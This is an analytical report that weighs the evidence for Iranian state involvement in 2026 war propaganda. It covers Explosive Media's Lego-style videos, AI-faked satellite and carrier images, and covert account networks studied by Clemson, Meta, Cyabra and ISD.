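The figure is more useful as evidence that the English videos' audience was overwhelmingly foreign, but it doesn't show how many of those viewers were American. The Asia Business Daily's *"Iran Is My Client"... Man Behind Anti-American 'Lego' Videos Speaks Out* described the videos as especially popular outside the West but gave no figures. Supporting Lesser's claim about Americans would require a breakdown by country, which nobody has published.

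### The link to Saeed Jalili

The Canadian unit also concluded that Explosive Media probably has a link to Saeed Jalili, a former nuclear negotiator who lost the 2024 presidential election. Jalili represents the supreme leader on the Supreme National Security Council, which makes him a senior official. The argument runs through one of the group's presenters and has four steps:

1. The presenter appears in more than twenty of the group's Persian videos, going back to its earliest posts.
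2. On 17 March 2026 the group's Instagram account listed a man who strongly resembles the presenter as a collaborator on a Lego-style video. Instagram requires a collaborator's approval for such a listing.
3. The same man worked on Jalili's social-media team during the 2024 campaign and went on appearing often on Jalili's official channels.
4. In June 2025 he appeared on Jalili's Telegram channel and told viewers to follow him at Explosive Media. The unit thought Jalili or his associates had probably agreed to this.

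The fourth step matters most because it suggests that Jalili's circle helped the group find an audience. But the posts cited in the study's endnote date from December 2024 and January 2025, months before Explosive Media's accounts existed according to the study's own chronology. Either the endnote cites the wrong posts, the group existed earlier than the unit thought, or the man was advertising something else.

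The remaining steps make a personal connection likely, but they don't show that Jalili or anyone else in government paid for the videos or chose their content. A job on a losing candidate's campaign isn't a job with the state. The evidence better supports the study's more cautious phrase, "likely linked", than the claim in its summary that the unit had "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state.

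### A government customer

Explosive Media has always called itself independent. When an Associated Press journalist suggested that the videos were too sophisticated for a group without government help, the group complained on X that Western media kept repeating a false claim. But in the BBC interview Mr Explosive called the Iranian government a "customer", while still denying that the group worked for it. Lesser later cited this admission to RFE/RL.

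The two statements can both be true, since a printing firm with a government contract is still a private firm. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, summarised the group's position as editorial independence. That independence depends largely on whether the customer paid to use finished videos or ordered new ones to its own specifications. Some accounts of the interview add that officials had directly commissioned several projects, but do not identify them. Mr Explosive repeated the claim of independence to CGTN in November.

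On the five-step scale, the group's videos are at least state-amplified, since Iranian state media have repeatedly shared them. The state broadcaster's English channel, Press TV, was still supporting the group on 2 December, when its *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) celebrated the group's inclusion in a list of influential Muslims. By the group's own account, some of its work is probably also state-commissioned. It is unknown whether that includes "L.O.S.E.R." or the other famous English videos.

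No public evidence shows that the group is state-run. Alimardani came closest, telling McNeil that anyone with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". Unofficial cooperation could mean only that an official left the group's internet connection on. IranWire, a news site critical of Iran's government, called the videos an extension of the state's propaganda machine and pointed to their national and religious symbols, but a sincere supporter would use the same symbols. The Jerusalem Post called the group "IRGC-linked" in July. Its article cites Loomer's accusation and the BBC interview, but neither establishes a link to the IRGC in particular.

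Several facts that would settle the matter are missing. Nobody outside has established which government body is the customer, how much it paid, or whether officials see the English scripts before release. It is also unknown who most of the team are and whether Jalili's office had any role after the group changed languages.

### YouTube's removal of the channel

YouTube suspended the group's channel on 27 March and terminated it in April, on the 12th according to Cline. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the channel had broken the company's rules on "spam, deceptive practices, and scams". The group gave the reason as "violent content" and asked whether Lego-style animations could really be violent.

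The difference matters because rules on violence cover a video's content, while rules on spam and deception often cover an account's behavior. If YouTube had found fake engagement, for example, that would help answer Lesser's question about how much of the videos' popularity was real, but the spokesperson gave no such details. Cline suspected that the US government had quietly encouraged the removal, but offered no evidence.

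Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, defended the group on 13 April. He accused YouTube of acting "to suppress the truth" about the war and to protect the American version of it. He called the channel independent and noted that the country responsible, the United States, was the home of Pixar and Disney.

The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the group much. Its videos stayed up on X and Telegram, although American media reported that Instagram had also removed its account. The removal also gave sympathisers a grievance. IranWire quotes the lead singer of the American rock band The Strokes telling a concert audience that the videos had "more facts than local news" and that YouTube or the government was deleting them.

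### Other makers and copycats

Lego propaganda is older than this war. A Chinese Lego-style film mocked America's response to Covid in 2020, and Russian propagandists circulated pictures of fake Lego sets showing soldiers' funerals before a 2025 election in Moldova. During the 2026 war, several other makers produced Lego-style or similar AI cartoons supporting Iran's side or used the format for their own causes.

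| Maker | Material | Degree of state connection |
|---|---|---|
| Revayat-e Fath, a state-run Iranian institute | A Lego-style video blaming the US and Israel for the Minab school bombing, which the IRGC-affiliated Tasnim agency shared on 10 March | State-run, judging by its apparent watermark |
| Unknown; posted by Iran's embassy in The Hague | A parody of Pixar's *Inside Out* in which demons in Trump's head tell him to lie | At least state-amplified |
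| Unknown; posted by Iran's embassy in Tajikistan | A video in which Jesus punches Trump into a fiery pit | At least state-amplified |
| Greek campaigners against the US base at Souda Bay in Crete | Lego-style videos calling for the base to close | Independent, as far as anyone has shown |

These makers are easy to confuse. The British channel GB News shared an Explosive Media video on TikTok with a caption crediting Iranian state television, and the post drew many views. The Canadian unit also found a growing number of copycats, so a Lego-style Trump is no longer good evidence of who made a video.

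A similar confusion arose in July, when the New York Post reported on a 37-year-old Iranian-American who had worked as a neonatal transport nurse in Milwaukee until the previous year. Israeli sites picked up the story. NEWSru.co.il called him the author of the viral videos in its headline, *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), and mako also promised to reveal who was behind them in its headline, *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026).

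The text of the mako article says only that he was one of the makers. He posts Lego-style videos under his own brand to nearly 160,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok, and calls himself a "Lego journalist". The article doesn't connect him to the team in Tehran. In April he discussed the Lego videos with RT and praised Iran's social-media strategy, and mako took the interview as a claim of responsibility. But in the remarks it quotes, he credits the animations to the Islamic Republic "and its supporters" in general.

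His videos closely resemble Explosive Media's. In July he too celebrated Graham's death, in a video with more than 100,000 views, and he showed Loomer with a sniper's crosshairs on her head. A few days earlier, Loomer had attributed a video called "Bullseye Loomer" to Explosive Media. His crosshairs video and "Bullseye Loomer" could be two videos on the same theme or one video attributed to two makers.

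On this evidence, the former nurse is a sympathizer acting independently. His case also weakens the argument that only a government could produce such material, since he worked at a hospital in Wisconsin until 2025 and, as far as the reports show, had no state backing.

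## Fabricated images of the battlefield

From the first day of the war, people shared pictures and clips that, unlike Explosive Media's cartoons, were passed off as records of real Iranian strikes. Some were old footage with a new caption, the usual kind of wartime fake. Dale recalled for CNN, in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, that social media had been full of such fakes after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2026, people also used AI to make high-quality fake videos and stills.

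Fact-checkers could often show within a day or two that an image was false, but finding out who had made it was much harder. Some of the most popular fakes have no known link to Iran's government.

### The radar in Qatar

On 28 February the IRGC announced that it had "completely destroyed" an American AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar, which can track ballistic missiles from 5,000 kilometres away. Thompson (2026) noted in *Fact Check*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, that the Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, relayed the announcement on X without a picture. The next day the newspaper posted two satellite images, which it captioned as an American radar in Qatar before and after the attack.

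The "before" image is real, but it shows a US naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, traced it to a publicly available satellite photo from February 2025, according to the news agency UNB. DW's *Fact check* (2026) identified this as a Google Earth image dated 10 February. In the "after" image, the same vehicles are parked in the same places, although it was supposedly taken more than a year later, after a bombing. Some buildings have changed shape, and some structures do not appear in the first image.

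Google's AI tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the images they make or edit, and Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, reported that Google's detector had also found one. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* explains that the watermark doesn't reveal whether AI invented a picture or altered an existing one, so the original photo was still needed to show what had changed.

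The Tehran Times probably didn't make the fake. Schenk (2026), in *Fact Check*, found what appears to be the same pair of images on Facebook on 28 February, a day before the newspaper posted them. The Facebook post had no description, and Schenk correctly matched the site to the base in Bahrain. Whoever altered the Google Earth image presumably knew where it came from. The real radar is visible on Google Maps, so a forger who wanted to show it destroyed could have started from a picture of the right place. Most likely, someone at the paper found a picture of a ruined American base and carelessly or dishonestly attached it to the IRGC's claim. The image therefore counts as state-amplified on the five-step scale, and its maker is unknown.

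The picture was fake, but Iran had hit the radar. ABC News reported that experts had noticed damage to it in satellite imagery on 3 March, the same day that Thompson wrote that nobody had confirmed the IRGC's claim. In April, The Aviationist (2026) described newly published photos from the ground in which the damage looked worse than in the satellite imagery. Iran had also hit the base in Bahrain. Summers pointed out that genuine satellite images showed damage to the same dome that the forger had used AI to show as wrecked.

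None of this confirms that Iran "completely destroyed" the radar. But a reader who saw only the corrections could easily have concluded that it was unharmed. *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an article from the national security site The Cipher Brief, makes roughly this mistake when it lists the radar image with other fakes and concludes, "None of it was real."

The Tehran Times post and copies of it in several languages had millions of views combined by 9 March, according to Chopra (2026) in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. The original post alone had more than 950,000 views when DW checked it in late March.

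Such pictures also became harder to check as the war went on, because many commercial satellite companies restricted public access to their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting. Forgers took advantage of the shortage. DW describes an X account that impersonated MizarVision, a real satellite-analysis company in Shanghai, but listed its location as "Chinatown, Portland". The account posted a picture of a burning Qatari refinery in which all the explosions were at almost the same stage because someone had copied one plume of smoke several times.

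### The burning aircraft carrier

The IRGC also claimed early in the war to have attacked the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. US Central Command replied on 1 March that the missiles "didn't even come close". In this case, no evidence has emerged that the fakes were based on a real strike. A successful strike would have been hard to hide, since thousands of people serve on a carrier and other ships sail with it.

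Pictures supposedly showing the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire appeared online. *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one X post saying Iran had sunk the ship had 8 million views by midday on 2 March. One of the videos circulating at the time looked AI-generated, with oddly shaped planes in the water and flight deck markings that didn't match the real ones.

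Others needed no AI at all:

- A second video apparently came from the computer game Arma 3. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that it had already accompanied a similar false claim in June 2025.
- A photo of the ship's damaged deck was taken in 1967 and shows the USS Forrestal after a fire off Vietnam, as Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, established.
- A video of the Lincoln sinking was really of a 2020 fire on another American warship, the USS Bonhomme Richard, according to Thai PBS Verify's *Claim of Iran sinking US aircraft carrier*.

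The crudest AI version was a still image with the logo of Gemini, Google's chatbot, visible in one corner. Full Fact reported that people shared it hundreds of times anyway.

One person can make a fake and another present it as real, for different reasons. In late March, an AI video of a burning carrier spread on Instagram as footage of an Iranian missile strike. Sharon (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced it to an Instagram user who had posted it in August 2025, six months before the war, with a caption saying it was "10000% ai generated". That user advertised AI commercials and short films, and someone else later presented the clip as real.

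Another AI clip had a similar history. An Instagram account posted it on 17 March, calling the images shocking in a Portuguese caption but warning that they were unconfirmed and that AI fakes were common. On 7 September an X account reposted the clip as breaking news of an attack on two American carriers. Payne (2026) debunked it in another *Fact Check* the next day. By then the United States and Iran had been fighting again for weeks, which made the old clip more believable.

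### Counting the fakes

The best-known count is in the New York Times article *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson and Cardia, 2026), which identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks. The Times found them on platforms including X, TikTok and Facebook, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

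The number counts distinct items that journalists identified, so it is a minimum. It can't show what share of war footage was fake, because that would require a representative sample of the footage people were watching. It also doesn't show who made the fakes.

Many of the 110 fakes favoured Iran, but the Times' description doesn't support saying that all of them did, as FDD and The Cipher Brief later wrote. The Times wrote that the fakes "covered every aspect of the fighting", and its examples include invented troops protesting against the war.

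Brookings, a Washington think tank, tried to measure how common AI fakes were among disputed posts, using public data from X's Community Notes. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the war began. Over about two months, such notes made up 7% to 8% of all notes on X, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election.

That is a large increase, but more than nine in ten notes still didn't mention AI. The measure is also rough, because it covers every subject on X and its search terms included "bot" and "bots", which would catch complaints about automated accounts. Some notes will also have been wrong, since a user can call a real photo AI-generated. Brookings acknowledged this problem.

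### Cyabra's 145 million views

The largest figures come from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells services for detecting fake accounts and disinformation. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March. It reports a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign with more than 37,000 items, 145 million views and 9.4 million engagements, such as reactions. TikTok accounted for 72% of the views, Facebook for 18%, X for 9.8% and Instagram for almost none.

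It isn't clear what the 37,000 items are. Cyabra calls them "AI-generated or manipulated" in one place and "content units" that promote Iran's narrative in the war in another. The second description could include a lot of true material. The first pro-Iranian narrative Cyabra identifies is that Iran was successfully striking military targets across the region, which was partly true. ABC News verified damage at more than 25 locations on seven bases that housed American troops. A genuine video of one of those strikes would promote Iran's narrative without being disinformation.

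Most coverage of the report also missed that Cyabra attributes about 18 million "potential views", roughly 12% of the 145 million total, to content from fake accounts. The other 127 million or so views went to posts from accounts that Cyabra did not identify as fake. "Potential views" usually means an estimate of how many people could have seen something, so the fake accounts' share of actual views may have been lower.

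By Cyabra's own figures, fake accounts posted only a small part of what people saw, which is hard to reconcile with The Cipher Brief's summary of the study: "The content was not organic. It was engineered." Fake accounts can still matter more than their own views suggest, for example if their early likes lead TikTok's algorithm to recommend someone else's video.

Two other figures are also hard to reconcile. Cyabra refers to "tens of thousands" of fake accounts and gives a figure of 19%, apparently the share of all accounts involved that were fake. Even 20,000 fake accounts would imply more than 100,000 accounts in total, or nearly three for every item. This is possible if most of them only commented or reposted, but Cyabra doesn't explain it.

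A few very popular videos account for a disproportionate share of the 145 million views. Cyabra lists three videos of underground bases and enormous explosions, all from one TikTok account, with 7 million, 5 million and 1.1 million views. Together they make up about 9% of the total, while the average item had fewer than 4,000 views.

### The evidence for Iranian direction

Cyabra gives four signs of coordination: repeated narratives, reused videos and captions, recurring sets of hashtags, and bursts of posts. It describes two bursts on 5 March, one of 1,053 posts at about 07:00 UTC and another of 1,191 at about 11:00.

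Spread evenly over eight days, 37,000 items would come to a little over 190 an hour. Cyabra says the bursts lasted one to two hours, so they were roughly three to six times the average rate. A network acting on instructions could produce such bursts, but so could dramatic news arriving while people in Iran, Pakistan and India are awake. A comparison with ordinary posts about the war at the same hours would help to separate the two explanations.

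Cyabra links the campaign to Iran mainly by comparing it with operations it detected after Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Both portrayed Iran as winning, and both used the hashtag #israelterroriststate. This is weak evidence. Anyone who supports Iran in a war is likely to say that Iran is winning. Anyone can also copy a hashtag, and people who want attention have a reason to copy a popular one. The comparison also depends on Cyabra having correctly identified who ran the earlier operations.

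Lesser's evidence about the Basij network in January was considerably better, since it included near-simultaneous identical posts and Basij logos. The closest thing in Cyabra's report is a TikTok account that claimed to be in Los Angeles but was, according to Cyabra, in Iran. The account posted nothing for months before the war, then began posting AI videos, some with what looked like the AI prompt still in the caption. One video accounted for 2.9 million of the account's 3.3 million views. But Cyabra doesn't say how it located the account, and someone who bought an old account to make money would behave in much the same way.

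Cyabra also has a commercial interest in the subject, since finding a large, well-organised campaign advertises its ability to detect them. This is a reason to want the list of accounts and the test for fakeness, so that others can check them, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

Others have nevertheless treated the link as established. Brookings wrote that a recent report had traced a coordinated deepfake campaign "to the Iranian regime", and cited the same signs that Cyabra lists. FDD went further and blamed government-linked networks for most of the fake videos, but its brief gives no count to support this. The state's role in the Tehran Times image is clearer because a state-linked newspaper posted it openly.

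### Payment for views

The main rival explanation is that people post these videos to make money. X shares revenue with some of its users based on how many people see their posts, so a video of a burning aircraft carrier can earn money whether or not the person posting it cares who wins. *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), a bulletin from the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, concluded that many accounts were sharing AI war footage to make money from the platforms. It also found AI fakes on the other side, including videos from pro-Israel accounts that mocked Iran's army and leaders.

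This motive could produce most of the patterns Cyabra found. People who are paid for views copy the videos, captions and hashtags that are doing well, and post quickly while interest is high. A crowd of imitators can therefore closely resemble a centrally run campaign. Payment records, or signs that the same people controlled many accounts, would be better evidence, and the platforms hold most of it.

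On 3 March, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that users who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of revenue for 90 days. Brookings pointed out that enforcement relies on Community Notes and on metadata, the hidden information attached to a file. Users can remove metadata, and most proposed notes never become visible because contributors with differing views must first agree that they are helpful.

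FDD raised a different objection, that losing advertising money doesn't matter to a government account that isn't trying to earn any. This is true, but it is a weak argument against the rule if a large share of the fakes came from people posting for money.

The rule is also narrow. As announced, it covers AI videos but not old footage with a false caption, such as the footage of the Bonhomme Richard fire. It doesn't mention still images, such as the Tehran Times' satellite picture. It applies only on X, which accounted for less than a tenth of the views in Cyabra's study.

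### Real photographs called fake

Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real pictures. During the war, some people used fake forensic analysis to dismiss them, a practice the journalist Craig Silverman has called "forensic cosplay". The Cipher Brief describes two cases.

An X thread used coloured heatmaps to argue that professional news photographs from a bombed site in eastern Tehran were AI-generated. Such heatmaps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that a detector flags as suspicious. Forensics experts examined the ones in the thread and found that they made no sense, but the thread had hundreds of thousands of views before any correction.

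In the other, a fake "Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute" published what it called an Error Level Analysis of a New York Times photograph. This is a real technique in which an analyst resaves a JPEG image and maps how much each area changes. A pasted part may change by a different amount from its surroundings because its compression history differs. But the supposed institute had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post. Instagram and the screenshot would each have reprocessed the whole picture, which made the result meaningless. The institute's post still had more than 600,000 views.

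The Cipher Brief presents both cases as innovations by Iran but offers no evidence that Iranians were responsible for either. The first fits Iran's interests poorly, because photographs of a bombed site in Tehran show what the United States and Israel did, and Iran's government would normally want people to believe them. Supporters of the war, or Iranian opponents of the government, had a more obvious reason to call the photographs fake.

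Grok, the chatbot built into X, added to the confusion by wrongly labelling videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. EDMO had already recorded people dismissing authentic photos as fakes during the June 2025 war.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018. It means the advantage a person gains by calling true evidence fake once fakes are known to be common. Trump gave a good illustration of the opportunity on 15 March, when he accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and cited three examples. Cai (2026), in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, compared them with what Reuters knew:

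| What Trump said was fake | What Reuters had found |
|---|---|
| A successful attack on the Abraham Lincoln | Iranian state media had claimed a strike, but few Western outlets had repeated it |
| Iranian "kamikaze boats", which he said did not exist | Verified images of boats carrying explosives that appeared to attack two tankers, killing at least one person |
| A rally of 250,000 for Mojtaba Khamenei, which he said never took place | News photos of crowds in Tehran after his appointment, though no Western report with that figure in a brief search |

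Trump was right about the Lincoln, but the boats he dismissed as fake were real. The many fake pictures of the carrier made it easier to dismiss a deadly attack as fabricated too. Whether this counts as a liar's dividend depends partly on whether he knew the boats were real and partly on whether anyone believed him.

The best evidence on whether such denials work comes from a 2025 paper in the American Political Science Review by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When the scandal was presented in text, these denials raised support for the politician, including among supporters of the other party. The denials worked better than apologising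 or saying nothing.

The denials were largely ineffective when participants had seen the scandal on video. The Cipher Brief says only that the research centred on text, and speculates that better AI may have extended the effect to images and video. The experiments offer little support for this, but it could be right, since they took place before AI video was as convincing as it is now.

Such denials also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, so the experiments don't support the wider fear that they make people give up on knowing what is true. But the participants were answering a survey about one politician's scandal, and the result may not hold for people who see weeks of war footage in which many of the pictures are fake.

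## Covert social-media accounts

In 2026, several teams also looked for Iran's role by examining the accounts that posted the material. Their best evidence of Iranian involvement was fairly good, but it concerned accounts with small followings. They had almost no evidence of who ran the accounts with hundreds of millions of views.

### The false Latinas, Scots and Irish

Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub published the strongest case on 11 March. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) described at least 62 accounts that they considered affiliated with the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post's breakdown adds up to 61: 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky.

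Thirteen of the X accounts posted in Spanish and posed as progressive Latina activists in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Before the war, they attacked Trump, US immigration enforcement and the American seizure in January of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The rest posted in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England, Ireland or Northern Ireland. They used names like Lucy and Fiona and mostly stolen or AI-generated profile pictures. The supposedly Scottish accounts called for independence and the supposedly Irish ones called for reunification. Some of the Irish personas also claimed to be recent converts to Islam.

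The accounts were posting Iranian war propaganda within 24 hours of the first strikes. Some praised Khamenei as a martyr, and some shared an AI-generated image of a ruined American base. Ella Murray told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the accounts were easier to identify because they had posted the same footage with the same hashtags (*How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*).

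Murray and Linvill concluded that Iran was using every account it had, including ones poorly placed to reach Americans or Israelis. That seems right. A following among Scottish nationalists is of little use for changing American policy, and an account posing as a Scottish nationalist attracts suspicion when it suddenly mourns Khamenei. Whoever ran the accounts gave up months of work on these false identities to join the wartime campaign.

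### The evidence for the IRGC's role

The location data is the most direct evidence. X displays where an account appears to be based and which regional app store its owner used. Five of the X accounts used the Iranian version of the Android app and ten used the West Asian version. Instagram's data placed eight of its nine accounts in Iran. In total, 13 of the 61 accounts had a label naming Iran, and another ten had one naming West Asia.

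These labels can be wrong. A phone set up in Tehran may now be in London, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. The errors probably hide Iranian locations more often than they invent them, because an operator in Iran has an obvious reason to appear to be in Scotland, while few Scots have any reason to appear to be in Iran. The "Iran" labels are therefore stronger evidence of location than the labels that put the Latina accounts in France or Britain.

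Posting times and software help connect the accounts to each other. The 13 Latina accounts posted at nearly the same times and in nearly the same amounts, and all of them used X's web version. The timing is stronger evidence than the software, because millions of people use the web version, while 13 strangers spread from California to Chile would be unlikely to keep the same hours. The British and Irish accounts fell into several clusters, which suggested to the researchers that several people were running them.

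AI supplied some of the pictures, but people apparently did the rest. Murray and Linvill found no sign that a language model had written the posts. Darren Linvill told Tuquero that people running such campaigns create accounts by hand and gradually work them into particular communities. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that at least one supposedly British account made a mistake when copying another account's post, leaving a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, as someone might when switching between keyboards.

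The Basij accounts that Lesser studied in January went quiet when Iran cut off the internet, but the Clemson accounts became busy with war propaganda just as a new national blackout began. If their operators were inside Iran, as the labels suggest, the authorities had probably let them stay online.

This is good evidence that the network was Iranian and fair evidence that it had official help. It doesn't show whether the IRGC or the intelligence ministry was involved, because staff at both type in Persian. The attribution to the IRGC seems to rest largely on earlier work by the Clemson University Media Forensics Hub, which had found a network of fake British accounts on X that backed the Scottish National Party and denounced Israel. The Hub judged that the IRGC, or someone acting for it, ran those British accounts. It also reported that they had helped to spread at least one story connected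 with IRGC activity in a way that hid its origin.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the 2026 accounts have links to those earlier Scottish campaigns. If the earlier attribution was wrong, the new one may be too. Cyabra's comparison with its own earlier cases has the same weakness, but Clemson also has much more technical evidence. "Probably state-run" is a reasonable description of the network Clemson identified.

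### How many people the network reached

The X accounts produced 59,403 original posts, or about 1,260 each. Murray and Linvill thought the accounts' reach was fairly limited, though they counted thousands of reposts and a potential audience in the millions. Potential audience tends to overstate reach because it usually includes every follower of everyone who shared a post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported a smaller reach on its own platform. A spokesperson told Kornick (*Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*, 2026) that a third of the accounts Clemson had listed on the platform were inactive during the war and that the others had fewer than 2,000 followers combined. Bluesky removed every account on the list, and X suspended most of them.

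Murray said that real Scottish and Irish users had interacted with the accounts before the war. Kornick reported that most of the accounts were less than a year old and that the oldest dated from December 2023. That makes the operation younger than Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien implied when they wrote that the accounts had spent years building a following.

The IRGC did better under its own name. Its main X account had more than 150,000 followers when Europol, the EU's law-enforcement agency, targeted it in a crackdown between February and April. Europol said it had shut down thousands of IRGC-affiliated accounts across 19 countries. That total includes official accounts like this one, so it doesn't show how many were covert.

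### Meta's Iranian networks

Meta has data that Clemson could not get, such as the internet addresses and devices used to log in. Meta described two Iranian networks of accounts posing as Americans in 2026, and news coverage sometimes implied that both arose from the war.

Meta removed the first network in the last quarter of 2025, before its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) came out on 11 March, the same day as Clemson's study. The operation began on X in 2024 and reached Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted*.

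The accounts fell into two tiers. "Creators" had detailed life stories and several AI-generated photos each. They included a supposed Albanian cartoonist, a campaigner for women's rights and an American political scientist with a doctorate. There was also a made-up media brand called Insighted 360. "Amplifiers", which had much less developed personas, liked and commented on the creators' posts. The creators reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian figures and tagged those figures, probably hoping they would share the creators' posts in return.

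The effort mostly failed. About 41,000 accounts followed the 294 Instagram accounts, but Meta found negligible engagement from real communities. After Meta removed them, the operators tried to return with simpler accounts. Some commented on protests and the crackdown inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and did almost nothing, presumably because they were being kept for later use. Meta removed these as well.

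The second network appears in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August and covering mainly the first half of the year. It was much smaller, with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, but it had about 79,400 followers on Instagram, or roughly 2,600 per Instagram account, compared with 140 per account for the earlier network. The operators claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. They ran political meme accounts and connected only through American and Canadian internet addresses.

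A spokesperson told Axios that the network had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The operators messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but nobody accepted. Meta also passed information about the network to American law enforcement.

This is the best evidence that covert Iranian accounts found an American audience in 2026. It isn't clear how much of what they posted was about the war. Meta lists anti-Republican material, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and immigration as the main subjects, and doesn't mention the war.

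The two reports describe five Iranian networks in all, and only two of them mainly targeted the United States.

| Main target | Report | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Whom Meta linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with a smaller part in Iraq | March | 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages, 294 Instagram accounts | 41,000 on Instagram, 15 on Pages | Individuals in Iran |
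| Azerbaijan | March | 367 Facebook accounts, 3 Pages, 360 Instagram accounts | 34,000 on Instagram, 4,000 on Pages | Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany |
| United States | August | 4 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts | 79,400 on Instagram | Actors in Iran |
| Azerbaijan | August | 15 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 96 Instagram accounts | 77,200 on Instagram, 23,600 on Pages | Azerbaijanis in Iran |
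| Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan | August | 23 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 1 group, 11 Instagram accounts | 4,200 on Instagram, 12,800 on Pages, 400 in the group | Actors in Iran |

The second Azerbaijani network relied most heavily on fake news outlets. Its operators gave each invented local outlet a single subject, such as religion or criticism of the EU, and avoided openly praising Iran. They also made videos with AI-generated characters that criticised Azerbaijan's domestic policies.

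Meta doesn't name an Iranian state body in any of these cases. This is probably deliberate, because Meta does name state-linked organisations when it thinks it can. The March report attributes a Pakistani network to the Pakistani military's public relations wing, and the August report attributes several Russian campaigns to ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded. "Actors in Iran" is a weaker claim than either of these. The accounts probably had some official backing, given how much effort went into them and how little money they could have made, but Meta hasn't shown this publicly.

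Covert accounts also helped Iran's opponents. The largest network in the August report that was aimed partly at Iran came from Israel and had 1,044 accounts and about 248,000 followers on Instagram. Its messages to Iranians attacked their government. Meta thought a company was running the network for several clients.

### A billion views and no known owner

All these audiences look much smaller than the ones in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). ISD studied two networks of pro-Iranian accounts on X, which it named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War, between 28 February and 27 March.

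| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views | 772 million | 370 million |
| Likes | 14 million | 1.5 million |
| Share of the accounts' reposts that came from inside the network | 82% | 91% |
| Apparent location | West Asia | Mostly South or Southeast Asia |
| Typical disguise | News outlets from Iran, Russia, China, India or North Korea | News, military and "parody" accounts |

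ISD's analysts found the first accounts in X's algorithmic "For You" feed, then looked for others with similar names, locations and reposting habits. Most of the evidence for coordination is good. All the Verified4War accounts changed their usernames in March, and the network's main account, "Times of Iran News", had changed its name 69 times since 2021. Seven accounts posted the same picture of Netanyahu within 24 hours, with similar captions saying he was dead.

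The percentages in the table describe what the accounts reposted, so they don't show that the networks mainly reached their own accounts. Verified4War accounts reposted "Times of Iran News" nearly 300 times, which was 35% of their reposts, so they made about 850 in total. Their own posts were reposted 410,000 times, and almost all of those reposts must have come from accounts outside the 18. Some could have come from bots that ISD hadn't identified, but the figures don't suggest that the 18 accounts became popular by sharing each other's posts.

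X's algorithm recommended the posts, and ISD's analysts received browser alerts about them. The accounts bought blue ticks, which used to indicate that X had verified the holder's identity. Accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to BRICS4CLICKS posts over 2,000 times.

Much of the content was false. BRICS4CLICKS posted praise for Nazi Germany and AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed jets. A Verified4War account called "USA ARMY NEWS" got 16.5 million views for a rumour that Netanyahu had died. ISD concluded that the networks wanted to amuse people, not to convince or deceive them. Many people no doubt found the posts entertaining, but ISD's conclusion is hard to reconcile with fake news outlets reporting invented deaths.

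BRICS4CLICKS' most popular post, with more than 16 million views, listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Many people therefore got news about the strait from an account whose owner they couldn't identify.

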